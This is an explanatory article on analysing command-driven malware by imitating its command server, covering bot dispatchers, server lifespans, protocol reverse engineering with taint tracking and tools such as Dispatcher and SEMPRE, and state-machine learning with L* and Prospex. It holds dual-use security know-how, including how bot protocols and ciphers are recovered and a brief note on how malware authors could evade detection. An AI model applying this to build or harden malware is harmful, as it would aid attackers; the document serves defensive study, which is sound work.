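# Exposing the functions of command-driven malware by imitating its command server

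## Why a bot without its operator shows so little

Command-driven malware is malicious software that does most of its work on orders from a remote operator. The operator infects a machine with a small program, called a bot, and then sends it commands over the internet, such as to copy a file, record what the user types, or flood a website with traffic. The machine the operator uses to send orders and receive results is the command server, often written C2 or C&C, for "command and control". Many bots under one operator make up a botnet. Remote access trojans, which give an operator control of individual computers, also count as bots because they wait for orders in the same way.

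Defenders need to know everything a bot can do, because that determines what a victim may have lost and what to look for on other machines. Running the bot on an isolated machine often fails to show this. If nobody sends an order, the code for stealing files or launching attacks never runs, and the analyst records little beyond an attempt to contact the command server. Analysts therefore supply the orders themselves, by replaying recorded traffic or by building a fake command server that uses the bot's protocol. How well this works depends on the steps between the bot receiving a message and running the code that message is meant to start.

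### From start-up to the report of results

Most bots run in much the same way. On starting, a bot may check whether it seems to be on a real victim's machine, and may arrange to start again after a reboot. It then connects to its command server, whose address is usually stored in the program. In the handshake that follows, the bot identifies itself, and the two sides may agree on an encryption key or exchange proof that the server is genuine. The bot then enters a loop called the dispatcher, which reads one message at a time, picks out the command number and jumps to the matching code, called the command handler. The handler carries out the command, the bot sends back the result, and the loop repeats. Between commands, short keep-alive messages confirm that the other side is still connected.

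Bots wait for commands in different ways, and Borzacchiello, Coppa and colleagues describe two examples in *Reconstructing C2 Servers for Remote Access Trojans with Symbolic Execution*. NetWire, which criminals have used since 2012, opens a network connection and keeps it open. It sends the server a value computed from the clock, then combines the data it receives in return with a password stored in the program to make an encryption key. The variant they studied has 51 commands, including ones that send a heartbeat, take a screenshot and steal browser passwords. GoldSun, which dates back to 2004, fetches its commands over the web. It sends a request with the victim's host name and network hardware address, undoes the reply's simple scrambling, checks that the text begins with two @ signs and takes the third byte as the command number. It has 16 commands, and the server must send the first,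 an echo, twice before the bot will act on any other.

NetWire can receive an order at any time while its connection is open, but GoldSun can receive one only in reply to a request it has sent. An imitation server therefore has to wait for GoldSun's request and then reply in the right form.

A bot may do some things without orders. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, by Antonakakis, April and colleagues, describes how Mirai, the malware that turned hundreds of thousands of cameras, routers and video recorders into a botnet in 2016, looked for new victims by itself while it listened for attack commands. Running such a bot alone can show how it spreads, but will not show the attacks its operator built it to carry out.

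### Reading the code and running it

Analysts study malware in two standard ways. In static analysis, they read the program without running it, using tools that turn machine instructions into something closer to source code. This can find the server's address, the dispatcher and every handler, even for commands that no one ever sends. But it is slow. Borzacchiello and colleagues write that individual commands are usually simple, but a trojan can have dozens of them, and they interact. Malware writers also pack their programs, compressing or scrambling the code so that it is restored only when the program runs.

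In dynamic analysis, analysts run the program in a sandbox, an isolated machine that records the files the program touches, its calls to the operating system and the traffic it sends. This is quick and easy to automate, but it captures only what the program does during the run.

In *The Circle Of Life*, Alrawi, Lever and colleagues (2021) both ran and searched the code of malware from a collection of more than 138,000 samples for routers, cameras and similar devices. They ran each sample they could for 60 seconds and saw bots switch off firewalls, scan for victims, install themselves and try to wipe the device. They saw no direct denial-of-service attack, in which many machines flood a target with traffic to knock it offline. But when they searched the code for function names and compared them with leaked malware source, they found 26 attack functions. Longer runs without a server would probably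 have added little, because about 95% of the malware reached, within 30 seconds, network calls that either block or loop forever. The function names prove that the attack code is there, but they reveal little about what it does when an operator uses it.

An analyst may not be able to study a bot by connecting it to its live server. The server may refuse connections from an unexpected network or at an unexpected hour. A company that has just found a bot on its machines may forbid any contact, because a connection would alert the attacker to the discovery. An operator who does answer sends only the commands needed at the time.

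Davanian and Faloutsos (2022), in *MalNet*, give a sense of how few that can be. Over a year they collected 1,447 bots for small devices, ran each on the day it became public, and let those that reached a live server keep talking to it for two hours, with all other traffic blocked. They recorded 42 attack commands, which went to just 20 of the bots. (They looked only for orders to attack, so other kinds of order may have gone uncounted.)

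Listening for commands longer reveals more of a bot's functions, up to a point. For five months from September 2016, the internet company Akamai ran a program that posed as a Mirai-infected device and listened to the command servers it found. Antonakakis and colleagues report that it received some 64,000 commands from 484 servers, which came to 15,194 separate attacks once they had merged the repeats. Of the ten attack types, HTTP floods accounted for 2,736 attacks and the rarest type for 318. An analyst who saw only 42 attacks, drawn at random in those proportions, would have about a 41% chance of missing the rarest type altogether. In practice the chance would be higher, because one operator tends to send the same order repeatedly.

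### How long a command server lasts

All of this assumes that the server is still up, but command servers for malware on small devices often last only days. In *Disposable Botnets* (2022), Tanabe, Watanabe and colleagues used decoy devices to collect malware in three periods between 2016 and 2021. In the first two periods, about 70% of the command servers were active for five days or less and 90% for 14 days or less. In the last period, from January 2020, about 90% were active for less than five days.

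These figures may understate how long servers last, because the researchers counted the days between the first and last time a captured bot pointed to a server, and a server can easily run before and after those dates. In a smaller, more direct experiment, they left 50 bots running for up to seven days and allowed through only the traffic to the command server. Most bots lost their server within one or two days; the shortest connection lasted 30 minutes and the longest 142 hours. Every bot then kept calling the same address instead of moving to a backup, and no operator had updated a bot before its connection ended. The operators seem to abandon their bots and infect devices afresh, which takes little effort when devices are so easy to break into. An analyst who runs an old bot will therefore usually see it call a single address where no server answers.

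Even when Davanian and Faloutsos ran each bot on the day it became public, 60% of those with a central server pointed to a dead one. They observed a lifespan of one day for 80% of the servers (their introduction gives "close to two thirds") and a mean of four days. Servers that sent attack orders lasted about ten days on average.

Some of these servers may not be dead. In a separate test, the same researchers probed seven live servers every four hours for two weeks, and 91% of the time a server that had just answered did not answer the next probe. Alam, Jain and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test for *BotScan*, probing every second day for 20 days, and the median server responded to one probe in ten. More than half of the address blocks in that test belonged to botnets without a central server, where infected devices act as the servers, so the figure may overstate how erratic ordinary command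 servers are. Still, one failed connection is weak evidence that a server has gone for good, and an analyst with a fresh bot should keep trying.

Uroz, Rodríguez and Gañán (2024), however, examined 549 domain names that bots from late 2022 and early 2023 had contacted. In *Empirical Analysis of Lifespan Increase of IoT C&C Domains*, they report lifetimes of months, significantly longer than earlier work had found. This is compatible with short-lived servers, because an operator can point the same name at one machine after another. Most bots in the data of Tanabe and colleagues did not use domain names. Of those that tried to connect, only about 10% used one in the first two periods and about 17% in the last. All these measurements concern malware on routers, cameras and similar devices. Windows malware often carries several addresses, so its operators may keep control of their bots for longer.

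### A toy bot with two commands

Borzacchiello and colleagues wrote a small artificial bot to explain their method. The bot connects to its server and keeps a one-byte counter that starts at zero. It then loops forever, reading messages of up to 64 bytes into a cleared buffer.

While the counter is zero, the bot compares each message with the nine characters MAGIC_STR. If they match, it sets the counter to one; otherwise it does nothing. Once the counter is above zero, the bot reads the second byte of a message as a command number only if the first byte equals the counter. Command 1 runs the program named in the rest of the message, and command 2 deletes the file named there. The bot then raises the counter by one, even if the command number was neither 1 nor 2.

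| Message, in order of arrival | Counter before | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC_STR | 0 | Counter becomes 1 |
| byte 1, byte 1, Program.exe | 1 | Runs Program.exe; counter becomes 2 |
| byte 1, byte 2, File.doc | 2 | None, because the first byte is out of date |
| byte 2, byte 2, File.doc | 2 | Deletes File.doc; counter becomes 3 |

An analyst who runs this bot with no server sees only an attempt to connect. A listener that accepts the connection and returns a standard reply does not help, since the bot discards the reply and sends no error that would hint at a valid one.

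Random guessing has almost no chance of passing the first step. Each byte of a random nine-byte message has a 1/256 chance of matching MAGIC_STR, so the whole message matches with probability 2^-72, or about one in 4.7 × 10^21. At a million guesses a second, a match would take around 150 million years on average. If the random message fills the whole buffer, the probability falls to 2^-80, because the tenth byte must be zero to mark the end of the string.

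Past that gate, the first byte of a random message matches the counter once in 256 tries, and the second is a valid command twice in 256. A random message therefore reaches a handler once in 32,768 tries, which takes about half a minute at a thousand messages a second.

However, the counter is one byte long, so after 255 it returns to zero and the bot requires the magic string again. A random sender causes this reset after about 65,000 messages on average. By then, the chance that both handlers have run is only about 40%, and the chance that neither has is about one in seven.

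Once the message format is known, three messages are enough to run both handlers. The bot contains all the information needed to write them, because it must include the test it applies to each message. The same is true of many real bots, and it is why Borzacchiello and colleagues could generate a working server for the toy bot from the bot alone. This doesn't work when the operator signs commands cryptographically and the bot can check signatures but not create them.

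### Counting what the analyst has seen

The aim is to make every handler in a bot run under observation. A natural measure of success is coverage, the fraction of the bot's handlers that ran at least once. The toy bot's coverage is 0 out of 2 with a dead server and 2 out of 2 with the right three messages. An analyst who triggers eight commands has covered half of GoldSun's handlers and less than a sixth of NetWire's.

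Measuring coverage requires the total number of commands a bot accepts, which running the bot cannot reveal. The total comes from finding the dispatcher in the code and counting its branches, so even an otherwise dynamic study needs some static analysis. Davanian and Faloutsos captured 42 attack commands but did not count how many each bot would have accepted, so their result cannot be expressed as a percentage. The count can also be ambiguous. In the published diagram of NetWire's dispatcher, commands 22 and 30 share a single node, which could count as one handler or two depending on the convention used. Studies can be compared fairly only if they count the same way.

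A high score can also overstate how much an analyst has seen, because a handler counts as exercised once its code has run, even if it did very little. If a random message happens to reach the toy bot's first command, the bot will try to start a program whose name is gibberish, and nothing will happen. GoldSun has three commands that each launch a program from a fixed location on the victim's disk. If the operator never put that program on the analyst's machine, the handler runs but the analyst doesn't see what the program does. Real handlers also contain branches and loops, so one command can behave differently with different arguments or on a different machine. A command that runs any program the operator names has no complete list of behaviours to cover. The most an analyst can establish about it is that the operator can run anything, which is usually what the defender needs to know.

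## Working out what the messages mean

To send a bot the commands its operator would send, an analyst has to know how the bot reads a message, including where the command number sits, what follows it and how the bot finds the end. Protocol reverse engineering recovers this information without a specification. An analyst can start from recorded traffic or from the bot itself, which is usually the better source.

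### Why traffic is weak evidence

A recording contains the bytes that passed between a bot and its server, but not what either side did with them. *Dispatcher* (Caballero, Poosankam and colleagues, 2009) points out that a number written as text could be a length, a port number, a sleep timer or a checksum. An analyst can rule out some readings by lining up messages and seeing which bytes change. But that takes a large and varied collection, and orders to bots are hard to collect.

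*SEMPRE* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of the handicap of working from traffic alone. Xu and colleagues ran several tools on 360 messages from eight well-documented protocols and scored how well each tool split the messages into fields. The F1 score combines the share of reported fields that are right with the share of true fields found, with 1 being perfect. BinaryInferno, which uses only traffic, scored 0.09, while BinPRE, which monitors a program as it processes each message, scored 0.39. The comparison is a little unfair to BinaryInferno, because its code was unavailable and Xu and colleagues had to rewrite it from the published description.

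Encryption makes the messages harder to interpret, since well-encrypted bytes look random. The spam botnet MegaD, the main test case in *Dispatcher*, sent its traffic through the port that encrypted websites use, but with its own cipher. An observer on the network could read only the two-byte length at the start of each message. But the bot has to decrypt an order before it can carry it out, so it contains the decryption routine and either holds the key or can work it out. An analyst can therefore let the bot decrypt the messages and then read the result.

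The bot's own code also determines which messages it will accept. Caballero Bayerri (2010), in *Grammar and Model Extraction for Security Applications using Dynamic Program Binary Analysis*, notes that programs often depart from the published specification even where one exists. A fake command server therefore has to match the bot's actual implementation, including its mistakes.

### Following an incoming message through the bot

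Taint tracking is the standard way to watch a program handle a message. The analyst runs the bot in an emulator, a simulated computer that can record every instruction. As a message arrives, the emulator marks each byte with its position, starting from 0. Whenever an instruction copies a marked byte or computes something from it, the result carries the same mark. This produces an execution trace, which lists every instruction the bot ran, the values it handled, and the message positions those values came from. The analyst then uses the trace to see what the bot did with each byte of the message.

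Comparisons with fixed values are the easiest to interpret. In Caballero Bayerri's example, a web server compares successive bytes of a request with the line-feed character until it finds a match at position 25. The run of failed comparisons ending in a success shows that a line feed marks the end of a field, and that the field started where the run did. The byte before every such match is a carriage return, so the full end marker is two bytes long. His method ignores runs shorter than three positions, which could be accidental. It collects all the comparisons before looking for runs, because some programs, including the Apache web server, search backwards.

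A single successful comparison usually means that the bot requires a particular value at that point in the message, such as a version number. If the bot compares the same bytes with several values, and what it does next depends on which one matches, those bytes are probably the command number.

A program uses a length field to skip over a field of variable size. It may add the length to an address, or step forward in a loop that stops after that many bytes. If marked bytes feed into either calculation, the method treats them as a length field, and the field they measure as running from there to the place where the program resumes reading. If the next field has a fixed size and the program never reads it, the method mistakes the two fields for one.

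The analysis identifies fixed-size fields by finding bytes that the program uses together, such as when one instruction loads positions 12 to 15 as a single number. On the 32-bit machines of the time, an instruction handled at most four bytes, so the analysis splits longer fixed-size fields into four-byte pieces.

The best evidence of what a field is for comes from calls to the operating system, whose functions have public documentation. A program opens a network connection by calling a function that takes an address and a port in known positions. If the address came from four bytes of the message and the port from two others, the analyst can label all six. Similarly, bytes that reach the sleep function are a timer, bytes that reach the function for opening files are a file name, and bytes that the bot writes to disk are stored data. Caballero and colleagues' tool has descriptions of more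 than 100 such functions. It also labels as a cookie any bytes that the bot copies unchanged into a later reply. An analyst who replays old traffic needs to know where the cookies are, because the bot's reply must match what the server sent.

The toy bot shows how this works and how it can mislead. Suppose the bot has already accepted the magic string, so its counter is 1, and now receives byte 1, byte 1 and Program.exe.

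| Position | What the toy bot does with the bytes | Natural reading |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Compares the byte with the value 1 | A fixed value that every message must carry |
| 1 | Compares the byte with 1, then jumps to a handler | The command number |
| 2 onwards | Passes the bytes to the function that starts programs | A program name |

The byte at position 0 is a message counter, not the constant it appeared to be. The bot compared it with its own counter, which was 1 at the time, so the next message must start with 2. The analyst can discover this by tracing a second message or by checking where the bot got the value it compared with the byte. A constant is stored in the program's code, whereas the counter is stored in memory that the bot keeps changing.

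The trace may also contain no sign that the bot can delete files. If the bot checks for command 1 first, it never compares the byte with 2. An unknown command number, such as 9, would be more informative, because the bot would have to compare it with both values. This doesn't always work for bots with many commands, because compilers often turn a long list of cases into a table lookup, which leaves only a check against the highest number.

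Failed comparisons also reveal the magic string. A simple string comparison checks one character at a time and stops at the first mismatch, so the trace of a message with the wrong first character contains the correct one, M. A message that starts with M then reveals the second character, A, and so on. Nine failed messages reveal all nine characters, and the tenth message passes the check.

### Rebuilding the messages the bot sends

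An analyst who plays the operator also has to understand the bot's replies. Working out their meaning by watching a program read them would require the server's software, which analysts rarely have. Marking the bytes the bot receives and tracing them doesn't help much either, because most of what a bot reports comes from the infected machine rather than the network.

Caballero and colleagues wrote Dispatcher to solve this problem. The tool shares its name with the loop in which a bot reads commands, so a capital letter marks the tool. They observed that a program builds a message by copying pieces from different places in memory into one block, called a buffer. If an analyst can find where each piece came from, the boundaries between pieces show where one field ends and the next begins. They call this technique buffer deconstruction.

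Dispatcher starts when the bot passes the finished block to the function that sends it, or to the encryption routine if there is one. It follows each byte of the block backwards through the trace, past instructions that only moved it, until it reaches a constant in the program, another place in memory, or an instruction that calculated the value. Neighbouring bytes belong to the same field if they came from neighbouring addresses in the same buffer, and a new field begins where their origins are unconnected. Dispatcher then repeats the process on each source buffer to build a tree of nested fields.

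One of MegaD's messages, a 58-byte report about the infected machine, consists of a two-byte length and a 56-byte encrypted part. The encrypted part contains a version number, a message type, an identifier for the bot, another length, a block of information about the machine, and padding. That block holds a dozen items, including the processor, Windows version, amount of memory and network address.

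To label these items, Dispatcher runs the system-function method in reverse. It marks the data that certain functions return, such as the clock time, the computer's name or the contents of a file, and checks which marks appear in the outgoing message. Keyboard input is one of the sources it recognises, so the structure of a keylogging bot's report would show that it logs keystrokes. Dispatcher identifies length fields by separate rules, looking for a call to a function that measures text, a subtraction of a buffer's start address from its end address, or a counter that rises as a loop fills the field.

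This works only if the bot builds the message from separate pieces. If the bot stores a whole reply as one ready-made string, Dispatcher finds only one field, even if the protocol defines several.

### Finding the encryption routine

These methods need readable text. If the protocol is encrypted, the analyst must find where in memory the bot holds each order after decrypting it and each report before encrypting it. The text may be there only briefly.

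Ciphers scramble data with long runs of arithmetic and of bitwise operations, which combine or shift individual bits. Most other code spends more of its time moving data, comparing values and jumping. Dispatcher therefore calculates the proportion of arithmetic and bitwise instructions in each function call in the trace, excluding instructions from any other functions it calls. It flags the call if the proportion is above 0.55 and the function ran at least 20 instructions. The rule also catches compression, checksums and other forms of encoding, which an analyst needs to find as well.

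Dispatcher then has to pick out the message. An encryption routine reads the message, the key and perhaps some fixed tables. Only the message changes from call to call, so Dispatcher takes the input that varies as the message. For decryption, it takes the data that the routine writes and the program later reads.

An earlier tool, ReFormat, was designed for programs that finish decrypting a message before they start to interpret it. MegaD instead decrypts eight bytes, processes them and moves on to the next eight, and in some messages it also decompresses data along the way. Dispatcher can handle this because it treats each call separately.

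Caballero and colleagues tested the rule on 20 traces containing about 3.6 million function calls. Four traces came from MegaD, one from a web server with an encrypted connection, and 15 from browsers, servers and Windows services. Dispatcher found every encoding routine they knew to be there, including MegaD's decryption, encryption and key-generation routines. They report 87 false alarms, a false positive rate of 0.002%.

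That rate is so low partly because its denominator includes every function call in the traces, and nearly all of them look nothing like a cipher. An analyst would care more about the list of flagged functions, which had 30 distinct entries. Caballero and colleagues counted nine of them as false alarms, though they could identify only two of the nine and classed the rest as wrong to be cautious. Even if all nine were false alarms, a list of 30 is short enough to check by hand. The test is weaker evidence about malware in general, because MegaD was the only malicious program among the 20 traces known to use encryption. A malware author who knows the rule could also pad a cipher with pointless copying until the ratio drops below 0.55.

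### What Dispatcher recovered from MegaD

In 2009 MegaD was one of the most prevalent spam botnets, and as far as Caballero and colleagues knew, nobody had published a description of its protocol. Their traces contained 15 different messages, seven that the bot received and eight that it sent. Dispatcher recovered the structure of all 15, and the researchers used its output to write a formal grammar, a set of rules that a standard parser can use to read the messages.

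Dispatcher identified 11 kinds of field meaning: network addresses, ports, host names, lengths, sleep timers, error codes, fixed keywords, cookies, stored data, padding and information about the machine. Together these show how the botnet worked. The bot asked its command server for work and described the machine it was on. The server then named a mail server where the bot should test whether it could send email. Finally, the bot collected a message template and a list of addresses from a separate spam server.

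Dispatcher missed the field that gives the total length of each outgoing message, because MegaD calculates it with address arithmetic too complicated for the tool to follow. It also could not determine the meaning of two fields in incoming messages. One was a number that the bot checks and then seems to ignore. The other was the message type, which anyone imitating the server needs most. The researchers identified the message type by looking for a field that the bot compares with several constants and whose value changes the layout of the rest of the message. Dispatcher also labelled some constants in the bot's reports as keywords but could not determine their purpose, since only the server uses them.

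Caballero and colleagues had no official specification to compare the grammar against, so they tested it on a new recording of one of the conversations they had already analysed. The parser read every message in it and rejected messages that didn't follow MegaD's format. This is good evidence that the field boundaries are right for those messages, but weaker evidence for the labels, because a parser accepts a field of the right size whatever its name. The researchers also used the grammar to alter one of the bot's reports to its live command server, which then behaved as if the report were true.

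To measure accuracy against known answers, the researchers compared Dispatcher with Wireshark, a widely used traffic analyser that relies on hand-written protocol descriptions, on 12 messages from four public protocols (HTTP, DNS, FTP and ICQ). On the smallest fields, Dispatcher made five errors and Wireshark made 34. Most of that gap arose because some of Wireshark's descriptions omit end markers and others merge them with the preceding field. On larger groups of fields, Dispatcher made eight errors and Wireshark made none. Dispatcher also missed eight of the 14 length fields, because the programs under test had those lengths written into their code instead of calculating them. The researchers do not claim that Dispatcher is more accurate in general, and 12 messages would not support such a claim.

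More fundamentally, a trace covers only the messages the bot received or sent while the analyst was recording. The type numbers in the published grammar run from 0 to 37, but only 13 of those 38 values appear. Some of the missing numbers may never have had a meaning, but others may be orders the operator didn't send that week. A fake server written from this grammar could send only the seven kinds of message the bot had already received, so it would expose no new handler. The analyst has to get the remaining command numbers from the bot's code.

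### Using the bot's key on recorded traffic

Dispatcher works on messages that pass through a bot in the laboratory. Defenders often have recordings from elsewhere, such as a victim's network, that they also want to read. De Carli, Torres and colleagues (2017), in *Botnet Protocol Inference in the Presence of Encrypted Traffic*, built a system that uses the bot only to recover the cipher and key, then infers the message format from decrypted traffic.

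The system runs the malware in a sandbox and records its instructions. It looks for loops typical of ciphers, then tests whether each loop's inputs and outputs match those of a known cipher. It keeps only the loops whose output the malware sends over the network. If the key is the same in every message, or always appears at the same place in it, the system can decrypt any other recording of the same protocol.

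De Carli and colleagues tried the method on one sample from each of three malware families, Sality, Ramnit and ZeroAccess. It found all 216 uses of encryption that they had found by hand. All three families used the RC4 cipher. Ramnit and ZeroAccess had fixed keys, and Sality sent the key with the message. Ramnit's key was the same in 2012 and 2014.

Once the traffic is decrypted, the system sorts messages by type and looks for fields it can recognise by their contents, such as text, Windows programs, ZIP files, recent dates and listed network addresses. It then searches the remaining bytes for values that match the length, position or checksum of another part of the message. The data came to about 71,000 messages, many from a European internet provider's traffic. Extracting them took an analyst several weeks.

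De Carli and colleagues report that the system found 97% of the fields whose type it supports. The figure leaves out fields with a meaning specific to one family, such as the age that ZeroAccess attaches to each address it shares. ZeroAccess also dominates the count because it sends long, repetitive lists of addresses. The finished specifications matched handwritten ones on 410 of 473 supported fields, or 87%. Without the one ZeroAccess message type that carries the long lists, they matched on 148 of 207, or about 71%. For Ramnit, which has 29 message types and so most resembles a bot with many commands, they matched on 124 of 168.

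The specifications are still useful for spotting infected machines. Detection rules that De Carli and colleagues generated from them matched 96% to 100% of each family's messages and raised no false alarms on ordinary traffic. Imitating a server requires more accuracy, because a single wrong field can make the bot discard an order.

The method also requires a familiar cipher and a key that the system can recover. MegaD's custom cipher would match nothing on the list, although Dispatcher's ratio detects it easily. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (2026), which describes reverse-engineering tests for AI agents, includes a protocol that deliberately poses the same difficulty by using a standard cipher's structure with different constants. NetWire poses another problem because it makes a new key for each connection. An analyst could read its messages in the sandbox, but the key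 found there would not decrypt traffic recorded from an earlier connection.

### Language models and taint traces

Older tools use fixed rules to turn a taint trace into a list of fields, and these rules tend to be brittle. BinPRE, the best earlier tool in the comparison by Xu and colleagues, recognises a file name by its ending, so it overlooks names without a familiar one. It also handles each field mostly on its own, so it can miss that one number gives the length of the next field.

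SEMPRE replaces the rules with a language model that works from the trace. It runs the program on a message and records which instructions touch which bytes and where the program loops. The model proposes up to five places where the first field might end, scores each against this record, and continues from the most plausible. If part of the message looks like a separate message with its own format, SEMPRE analyses that part in the same way. After the model labels the fields, SEMPRE keeps the labels in which the model is most confident and splits the rest of the message again, so that it can use a newly identified length field to correct a misplaced boundary.

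On the eight public protocols, SEMPRE scored 0.76 for finding fields, against BinPRE's 0.39. It scored 0.72 against 0.14 for identifying each field's data type, and 0.74 against 0.35 for identifying its role, such as command or length. The gain is largest when messages are nested or have many dependent fields. On Modbus, a simple industrial protocol, BinPRE was already perfect. Xu and colleagues use a stricter measure than BinPRE's developers did, counting whole fields rather than individual boundaries.

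A language model may have memorized public protocols during training, so Xu and colleagues repeated the test with an instruction not to use any knowledge of the eight protocols. The score for finding fields fell only slightly, from 0.76 to 0.72, but the scores for type and role fell to 0.45 and 0.43. The model therefore seems to split messages mostly by using the trace, while much of its labelling depends on what it learned in training. The test is imperfect because an instruction can't remove that knowledge. When the model was given the same instruction without any traces, its score on one protocol, DNS, went up.

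The researchers' malware test used ten messages between a variant of Mirai and its command server. Mirai reads each message twice, which violated BinPRE's assumption that a program reads its input once, and BinPRE's accuracy fell almost to zero. Even with a hint about the second reading, BinPRE scored 0.55 for finding fields, while SEMPRE scored 0.83 with or without the hint and split nine of the ten messages perfectly. This is encouraging, but Mirai's source code has been public for years and may have been in the model's training data. The test that forbade prior knowledge did not include Mirai. A bot whose code nobody has published would be a better test.

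SEMPRE's labels are coarser than Dispatcher's. It distinguishes six roles, including command, length, checksum and file name, but has no label for a network address, a port or a sleep timer. Xu and colleagues kept the list short to match BinPRE's and say it is easy to extend. Like the older tools, SEMPRE works on whole bytes, so it can't separate several on-off settings packed into one byte. Long traces can also exceed the model's input limit, which for one protocol left room for less than a tenth of the recorded evidence. Malware authors could make the evidence less useful by reading fields in random order or copying them through temporary buffers, a problem Xu and colleagues leave to future work. SEMPRE also analyses each message separately, so it doesn't show the order in which a bot will accept them.

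## Working out the order in which messages are accepted

A bot can ignore a correctly formed command because it arrives too early. GoldSun ignores all other commands until its server has sent the echo command twice, and the toy bot discards every command sent before the magic string. A command can also depend on an earlier one. For example, a bot that streams pictures from a victim's webcam may accept the command to compress them only once the stream is running. An analyst who sent each known command once to a freshly started bot would wrongly conclude that many of them do nothing.

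The analyst needs a protocol state machine, a model of which messages a bot accepts after which others. A common form is the Mealy machine, which has a finite set of states, including a start state, and rules that give the next state and the output for each state and input.

If the toy bot had no sequence number, the magic string would unlock it for good, and every later message would consist of a command number and a name. The inputs would then be login (the magic string), run and delete. The bot never replies, so the outputs are what the analyst sees on the isolated machine: nothing, a program starting, or a file disappearing. The bot has two states, locked and open. In the locked state, every input produces nothing, but login moves the bot to the open state. In the open state, run starts a program, delete removes a file, login does nothing, and the bot stays open whatever arrives.

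A Mealy machine suits this task better than a finite automaton because the analyst wants to know what each command does at each point in the exchange. A finite automaton is simpler, but it only sorts sequences of messages into valid and invalid ones.

### Finding the states by experiment

At first, the analyst knows the inputs but not the states. L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987 and others later adapted to Mealy machines, works out the states by experiment. It relies on the fact that if a bot reacts differently to the same message after two different histories, those histories must have left it in different states.

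L* keeps its results in a table with a row for each history and a column for each possible next message. It begins with the empty history and the three one-message histories, so the first table has four rows and three columns. To fill in an entry, the analyst starts a fresh copy of the bot, sends the history and then the column's message, and records the reaction to that last message. The analyst also has to restore the machine each time, because otherwise a second delete command would have no file to delete.

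| Messages sent first | Then login | Then run | Then delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | nothing | nothing | nothing |
| login | nothing | program starts | file deleted |
| run | nothing | nothing | nothing |
| delete | nothing | nothing | nothing |
| login, login | nothing | program starts | file deleted |
| login, run | nothing | program starts | file deleted |
| login, delete | nothing | program starts | file deleted |

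The first four rows make up the first table. The rows for run and delete match the row for the empty history, so those messages seem to leave the bot in the same state. The row for login is different, so L* adds a second state. Finding where each input leads from there takes three more histories and nine more entries, for a total of 21 entries. All three new rows match the row for login. The table is now closed, meaning every history in it leads to a state already on the list, and the analyst can read the two-state machine from it.

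The bot did not visibly react to login in any of the 21 experiments, but L* detected the effect of login from how the bot handled later messages.

With *k* inputs and *n* states, the table has *k*(*nk* + 1) entries if single messages are enough to tell the states apart. The example leaves out the sequence number to keep the table small. The real toy bot has a state for each of the 256 values of its counter. It has 511 meaningful messages, made up of the magic string and the two commands with each of 255 possible first bytes, so its table would need about 67 million entries. *The Closer You Look, The More You Learn* (2021) describes a related problem, in which a learning program mistakes a message counter for part of the protocol's state and keeps finding seemingly new states without end.

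The practical answer is to hide the counter from the algorithm. In *Protocol State Machine Reverse Engineering with a Teaching–Learning Approach*, Székely, Ládi and colleagues (2021) let L* choose only the message type, such as "run", while a separate function writes the bytes and increases the counter each time. To write that function, the analyst must already know the message formats and which field is the counter.

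### Why a finished model can still be wrong

A closed table fits every experiment so far, but the bot may behave differently in a longer conversation. L* therefore uses an equivalence query to check whether the proposed machine is the same as the real one. If it isn't, the answer must include a counterexample, which is a sequence of messages on which the two differ.

Suppose the toy bot accepts delete only after it has run two programs. The table still closes at 21 entries, because no history in it contains two runs, and in the resulting model delete does nothing. The sequence "login, run, run, delete" is a counterexample, so L* adds a column for "run, then delete", which separates the history "login" from "login, run". Filling in the enlarged table exposes another difference, and the algorithm ends with four states instead of two.

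Nobody can answer an equivalence query with certainty for a program known only from its behaviour. Analysts usually approximate the answer by sending test sequences to both the bot and the model. In the two-run example, a random sequence of ten messages has a 44% chance of containing login, two runs and a delete in that order, so five random sequences would all miss the error only about 5% of the time.

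If 300 random sequences all agree with the model, the analyst can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such sequences would disagree. But this applies only to the kind of sequence the analyst tested. If the toy bot gets its sequence number back and a helper function fills it in, the bot locks itself again after 255 orders, when its counter wraps round. But L* will again propose two states, with run working at any time after login, and no number of ten-message tests will reveal the error.

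The choice of example messages can also mislead. If the test message for delete names a file that doesn't exist, delete appears to do nothing in every state. To deal with this, Székely and colleagues generate several messages of each type and keep those that produce different reactions. Their method can still discard a useful message if its effect appears only in combination with a message not yet generated. They used recorded traffic to find messages the method had missed.

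*The Closer You Look, The More You Learn* uses the program's memory contents as well as its replies to decide whether two histories have led to the same state. In the two-run example, the stored count of programs would reveal the hidden state. An ordinary Mealy machine has no clock, so it can't describe a bot that disconnects after a minute without receiving a message. *Active Learning of Mealy Machines with Timers* (2024) extends the approach to such systems.

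A correct model can be too large to use. Székely and colleagues applied their method to MQTT, a protocol in which a client subscribes to message channels. The state machine needs one state for each combination of subscriptions, so its size doubles with every channel. Similarly, a bot whose keylogger, camera and traffic relay could each be on or off would need eight states, although three two-state machines would describe it just as well.

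### Inferring the order from recorded sessions

An analyst who can't run thousands of experiments may have recordings of a few complete conversations. *Prospex* (Milani Comparetti, Wondracek and colleagues, 2009) was the first system to infer a state machine by watching a program handle such conversations. It models only the program that receives the messages, which the researchers call the server, although in their malware test it was the bot.

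Prospex records the program's execution under taint tracking and works out the format of each message, much as the tools in the previous section do. It then decides which messages are of the same type by comparing their formats, the code and system functions that ran while the program handled them, and their effects, such as replies sent or files opened. Each of the three counts for a third of the similarity score.

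Prospex next turns the sessions into a state machine. It first arranges them as a tree, in which sessions that begin the same way share a branch. This tree accepts only the recorded sequences, so Prospex has to merge states to make it more general. This is difficult because every recorded session is valid. Without invalid examples, the smallest machine that fits the sessions has a single state and accepts any message at any time.

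Prospex limits which states it merges by looking for prerequisites. If a message of one type always came before a message of another type, Prospex assumes the second requires the first. It also notes which messages appeared between the two, and assumes any other message in between would undo the first. It labels each state with the messages whose prerequisites have been met, and merges only states with the same label.

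Two short sessions from Agobot, a bot that takes its orders over a chat network, illustrate this. In one, the operator logs in, requests a network lookup, requests the bot's status and logs out. In the other, the operator logs in, logs out, logs in again, makes the same two requests in reverse order and logs out. The tree for these sessions has ten states. Every other command follows a login, with nothing but the two requests in between, so Prospex reduces the tree to two states, before and after login.

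For the full test, the researchers ran an Agobot sample against their own chat server and issued commands as its operator would. Prospex produced a machine with four states, which they compared with a reference machine they had made by hand. Precision is the share of sequences generated from the inferred machine that the reference accepts, and recall is the share of the reference's sequences that the inferred machine accepts. Prospex scored 1 on both. An existing algorithm called beams scored 0.56 for precision because it merged too many states.

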